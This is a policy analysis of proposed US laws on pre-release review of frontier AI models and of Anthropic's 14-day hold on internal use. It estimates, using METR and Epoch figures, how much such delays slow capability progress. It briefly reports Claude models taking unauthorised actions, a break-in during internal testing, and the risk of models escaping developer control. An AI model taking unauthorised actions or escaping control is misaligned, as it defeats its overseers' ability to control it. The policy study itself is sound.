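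To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Other federal agencies could not suspend the model.

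These terms would have made the June order against Fable 5 much harder to issue. The government would presumably have had to take its evidence to a judge before Anthropic lost any customers. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could produce the same exploit would have been a strong argument that there was no immediate danger. But a dangerous model could also stay available while the lawyers prepared their arguments, unless the judge could act within hours.

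Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. The judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI expected that unlicensed evaluators would compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim does credit the draft with good rules on companies' security and with ways of handling models that escape containment or automate AI research.

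Anthropic has since moved towards stronger rules. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that would require tests by state agencies or licensed third parties, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The government could block an unsafe model, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also reports, and risk assessments would cover internal training and use. The outline is not a bill, so it leaves open whether the government could act without a judge and how long a test could take.

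### The case for a deadline

Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace a national security review because outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job. His argument fits the evidence on hacking and weapons, where the most useful tests may depend on classified knowledge. It is weaker as a reason to choose the NSA over CAISI, which already works with the intelligence agencies.

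Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocates of binding rules wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow (ARI, 2026). Anthropic, for example, launched Claude Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo Research. However, a 30-day minimum would have helped more in that case than a 30-day maximum, and the American AI Security Act does not appear to stop the NSA from finishing its review early.

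Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The NSA's recommendations would be one such tool, because a developer would generally have to follow them before deploying the model.

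Developers would also benefit from a legal deadline because they would know the longest that review could delay a release, at least for models that need no repairs.

### The case against it

President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and has cited the risk that China will catch up. This objection is weaker against the American AI Security Act, which would delay public releases but let developers keep using their best models. Developers would lose revenue, but the United States would lose little of its lead in developing AI. The objection is stronger against the SAFE AI Act, which could delay internal use. To address competition with China, Amodei proposes tighter controls on chip exports to the country, which he argues would give American companies room to develop models more carefully.

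Users would bear most of the harm from a release delay, including those who want a better model for defence. The bill would not require the early access for critical-infrastructure companies that the executive order allows. If those companies had to wait for the NSA's review like everyone else, security fixes could be delayed.

A single time limit may also be too short for a new flagship model and needlessly long for a small update. The rule on substantial modifications helps with small updates if the Commerce Department defines the term sensibly. Congress could also copy the EU code's exemption for models that are similarly safe to one already tested.

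A bill limited to deployment would also not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test. Bogen's organisation worries that companies could capture the review or use it as a "regulatory moat" against smaller competitors. A 60-day wait is easier for a company that already sells other models than for one waiting to launch its first.

Politics may delay all of these proposals for longer than a review would delay a model. Any bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. That is enough to control both chambers but not to override a veto without Republican votes.

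The strongest objection to the American AI Security Act is that its deadline could allow the release of an untested model. Congress could partly address this by limiting default release. The NSA could run quick automated tests in the first week or two, as UK AISI planned to do in its pilot. A model that did no better in these tests than one already on the market could be released by default on day 30. A model with much stronger hacking or biological skills would need a decision before release, however long that took. Developers of the most capable models, who have the most to gain from a guaranteed release date, would then lose it.

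## Internal use before release, and Anthropic's 14-day hold

The American AI Security Act would apparently let a developer's staff keep using a model while the NSA reviewed it. How much this would help the developer depends on how long its staff usually have a model before the public does, and on how much the model helps them build its successor. Most of the evidence on both comes from Anthropic, which announced on 30 November 2026 that it would try waiting 14 days before using a new model to develop more capable ones.

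### How long models stay inside

Anthropic never released Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. *Anthropic Delays Mythos Preview, Offers Early Access to Defenders* (gentic.news, 2026) reports that the company gave selected defenders controlled access on 7 April 2026. The report is AI-generated, but its date fits Anthropic's April warning about Mythos's hacking ability. Anthropic launched Fable 5, the first publicly available model of about the same ability, on 9 June, 63 days after giving defenders access to Mythos.

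Anthropic had the model for longer than that. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had held Mythos back for four months. He was probably counting back from June, since four months from 7 April would end in August, well after Fable 5's launch. If so, Anthropic had Mythos by about early February, two months before any customer did. This date is inferred from a round number, and a model can exist for weeks before a developer lets ordinary staff use it.

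More recent cases come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff for 11 weeks, ending on 29 October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models from the assessment that Anthropic had trained but not released. The table shows how long each had been finished when METR published its findings on 5 November.

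| METR's codename | Training ended | Time unreleased by 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | July 2026 | 14 to 18 weeks |
| Model 3 | August–September 2026 | 5 to 14 weeks |
| Model 4 | September–October 2026 | 1 to 9 weeks |

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days later, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Either could be one of the three, since the codenames do not reveal the product names.

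Anthropic staff were already using unreleased models. In October, employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence of a real speed-up, because they came from informal Slack polls and one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company. The answers are much better evidence that staff were using the model.

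OpenAI's dates are less complete. Outside red-teamers had snapshots of GPT-4o for about ten weeks before its launch, so OpenAI must have had the model for at least that long. These cases suggest that a developer often has a major new model two to four months before the public does. It may have a small update for much less time before releasing it.

### The announcement of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" but that developers needed to slow down enough to proceed safely. He also outlined proposals for legislation and described several delays that Anthropic had imposed on itself, which affect different stages of the release cycle.

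| Delay | Length | What it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Later start to pre-training the next model | At least six weeks | The next model and anything built on it |
| Pause in the general release of some frontier models | Until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers | Customers' access |
| Later full internal deployment of one model | Not stated | Staff's use of that model |
| Wait before a new model helps build more capable ones | 14 days per model | Capability research with that model |

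Press accounts sometimes confused training delays with release delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. But Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times as *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, said that Anthropic moved the start of pre-training from November to January, and the Associated Press reported the same. The difference matters because a training delay makes Anthropic's own staff wait for the model, as well as its customers.

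The delay may also be longer than six weeks. A six-week delay from November reaches January only if the original date was 20 November or later. If Anthropic had planned to start on 1 November and now starts on 31 January, the delay is 13 weeks. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if safety and security progress did not satisfy him by January.

He also said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It set up restricted computing environments to make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and it reviewed training data to improve how its models behave, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Smaller research projects continued during the delay.

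Amodei called six weeks "substantial". According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, he reasoned that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If he is right, a six-week delay could use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. It would use up a larger share of any lead over OpenAI or Google, whose best models are closer to Anthropic's.

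### How the 14-day hold works

The hold starts when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances its capabilities. For the next 14 days, researchers may not use the model to develop more capable successors. They can use it for security and alignment research as soon as Anthropic approves it for internal use. The hold is meant to give them time to examine the model before it contributes to the next generation.

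The hold may add less than 14 days of delay. If Anthropic already takes ten days after training to approve a model for internal use, the hold adds only four. Most of a two-week hold could probably overlap with the tests a developer already runs before internal deployment.

Amodei recommended that the law he proposes require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance later ones, and that a qualified agency be able to extend the period. Anthropic's own hold is an experiment that the company can change, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, and Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen it over time.

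The longer period would change research much more. Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 within at most four months. If a 90-day wait had applied to all three, researchers would often have had to work with a model one or two generations behind the company's best. But the wait might have applied to fewer of them, because Amodei would limit it to models much more capable than their predecessors.

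OpenAI proposed a different approach on the same day. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each successive capability threshold. Unlike a waiting period, which has a known length, a threshold could stop a developer for a day or a year, depending on how quickly it can produce the evidence. The essay suggests that the first threshold should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model.

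### How a late release could slow the next model

Holding back a release does not automatically create a waiting period or delay training. To do either, it would have to reduce something the developer needs for research. This could plausibly happen in four ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

A company that sells a model later earns less from it and may have less to spend on computing power. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. But he did not connect any lost sale to a smaller training run, so the effect on computing power remains conjecture.

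The revenue lost to a delay of a few weeks also looks small. If a new model would add $10 billion a year to a company's revenue, a 14-day delay would cost about $0.4 billion and a six-week delay about $1.2 billion. By comparison, Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November. Its shares rose almost 16% on the day it announced the delays, so investors apparently did not see them as a serious loss, although a one-day price change has many causes. Lost revenue could matter much more if a delay lasted many months or the developer had little cash.

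Delaying a public release delays data on what people ask for and where the model fails, some of which could help train the next model. There is evidence that release helps developers improve safeguards. Anthropic refined Fable 5's biology classifiers after its launch, and OpenAI used the GPT-5.6 preview to check whether safeguards hindered legitimate users. The claim that a few weeks without user data would make the next model less capable is conjecture.

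METR's assessment counts somewhat against both of these routes. METR found no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of these obstacles changed several times during the assessment. But if data and computing power are not holding Anthropic back, losing a little of either should not slow it much.

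After Claude models took unauthorised actions, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave pre-training researchers safeguard and security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features. By the end of November the company had also moved dozens of people from its reinforcement-learning, pre-training and inference teams and was moving well over 100 more.

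Transferring pre-training researchers probably slows the next model, while transferring product engineers mainly delays features. Nobody has published an estimate of either effect. These transfers were a response to security problems and an effort to improve safeguards, so they are poor evidence of how much an ordinary pre-release test disrupts other work. METR interviewed only about 15 employees in its 11 weeks at Anthropic.

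Tests also need little computing power compared with training. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used about as much as 1,400 older chips provide in three weeks, whereas OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs. Permanent monitoring is a bigger burden, as OpenAI found with the monitors it introduced for Astra.

The evidence is strongest for the route in which models are barred from research, but this route applies only when a rule covers internal use as well as release. The export-control order against Fable 5 covered internal use by Anthropic's foreign staff, and the draft SAFE AI Act would cover it by requiring tests before internal deployment. Anthropic's 14-day hold deliberately restricts internal use.

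METR's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Without that assistance, the pace would be

1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18

times the earlier one, or 62% of the current pace. Fourteen days without it would therefore cost about five days of progress. The hold should cost much less than that, because researchers lose only the newest model and can keep using the previous one. A 90-day wait would cost about 34 days on the same assumptions, and the older the remaining models become, the closer the loss would come to that figure.

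The calculation is uncertain because it relies on METR's 80% figure, which METR called very uncertain. The figure also covers only the speed-up since the earlier period, when researchers already had some help from AI. If that earlier help was large, losing all AI assistance would set researchers back by more than five days.

### What the delays are worth in progress

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year recently. Dividing that by 365 and multiplying by the length of a delay converts days into index points:

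- 14 days × 15 ÷ 365 = 0.6 points
- 42 days × 15 ÷ 365 = 1.7 points

These are rough upper bounds, because the conversion assumes that progress stops during the delay. During Anthropic's six weeks, smaller research projects continued, and engineers could improve the data and methods for the postponed run. A company that starts training later may also have more computing power by then and so recover some of the lost time. During the 14-day hold, researchers can still use other models and prepare work for the new one.

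The bounds depend on the assumed pace, though, and 15 points a year may be too low for Anthropic. METR measured the company's progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, including models Anthropic had not released. Its central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

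The table shows some of these estimates applied to Epoch's rate, assuming that Anthropic's earlier pace was about 15 points a year and that the two versions of the index are comparable.

| Assumed pace | Points a year | 14 days | Six weeks | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's rate | 15 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 1.4 times that rate | 21 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| 1.9 times that rate | 28.5 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 |

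METR warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement, since it measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. It also thought progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is.

The six-week delay happens once, but the hold applies to every new model that advances Anthropic's capabilities. If Anthropic trained such a model every 56 days, the average gap between OpenAI's main releases, the holds would add up to 91 days a year. At Epoch's rate, that is at most 3.7 points, more than twice the bound for the six-week delay. If each hold slowed researchers by only 38%, as in the estimate from METR's figures, the total would be about 1.4 points a year, and lower still because they can keep using older models.

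### Whether holding models back slows development

METR's findings are good evidence that internal progress can continue, and even accelerate, while a developer holds models back. Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled during a period when it kept Mythos from the public for months and had several finished models unreleased. This evidence is limited because nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have moved if it had released each model immediately. But if the delays had seriously damaged its research, the company's results should have shown some sign of it.

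Developers describe their delays as expensive. Amodei wrote of "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment", and OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Neither statement shows that delaying a release slows research. OpenAI had also paused training, evaluation and some internal use, so the competitive loss came from stopping that work. Amodei mentioned both kinds of delay together, but a late commercial release loses customers and revenue, while late internal deployment deprives researchers of a tool.

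His proposals also suggest that he does not expect release rules alone to slow development. Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training and limited research with new models. Under the law he proposes, regulators could block training and internal use as well as release.

A release delay might slow other companies more than the company that holds the model back. Rivals can study a released model and sometimes train their own models on its outputs. Amodei acknowledged that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, a leading developer that kept a model private for an extra month could slow the industry slightly without slowing itself. This is plausible, but the evidence so far does not show how large the effect is.

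Delaying only the public release by a few weeks therefore probably delays capabilities by close to zero. The effect could become noticeable if the delay lasted long enough to reduce the developer's spending on computing power.

### What the public does not know

If release rules don't slow internal progress, a longer wait before release would leave developers with even more capable models that the public knows little about.

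*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the system card for Opus 5.5, released in September, estimated a speed-up in Anthropic's progress of at least 1.5 times. The card for another Claude model, Haiku 5.5, estimated 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9 times, because it included models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a jump with Mythos and still argue that the pace had not otherwise changed.

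Faster progress also means that the same wait creates a larger gap. A developer that keeps its best model private for four months is five index points ahead of the public if progress is 15 points a year, and 9.5 points ahead if progress is 1.9 times as fast. A compulsory 30-day review that did not overlap with those four months would add between 1.2 and 2.3 points to the gap.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that external observers and policymakers have difficulty judging the rate of progress because most research happens inside the companies, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid showing other developers how to go faster. Those are reasonable concerns, but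 the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

The missing information can bear on safety rules. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the assessment and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, and thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If she is right, it did so while some of the models responsible were still private. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

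Testing before release does not have to make this worse. Government testers would see a model earlier than they otherwise might, so officials would know more while the public waited. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture what it calls "employee-like access" to its models. The risk assessments in Amodei's outline would begin before release, when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally.

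A developer could also publish a short summary of a model's abilities and known faults when staff start using it, instead of waiting for the launch. This would not delay the release, though it would show rivals how far ahead the developer was. On 30 November, OpenAI said it would publish its progress over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though the figures are competitively sensitive. They would help outsiders most if they included models that OpenAI had not yet released.
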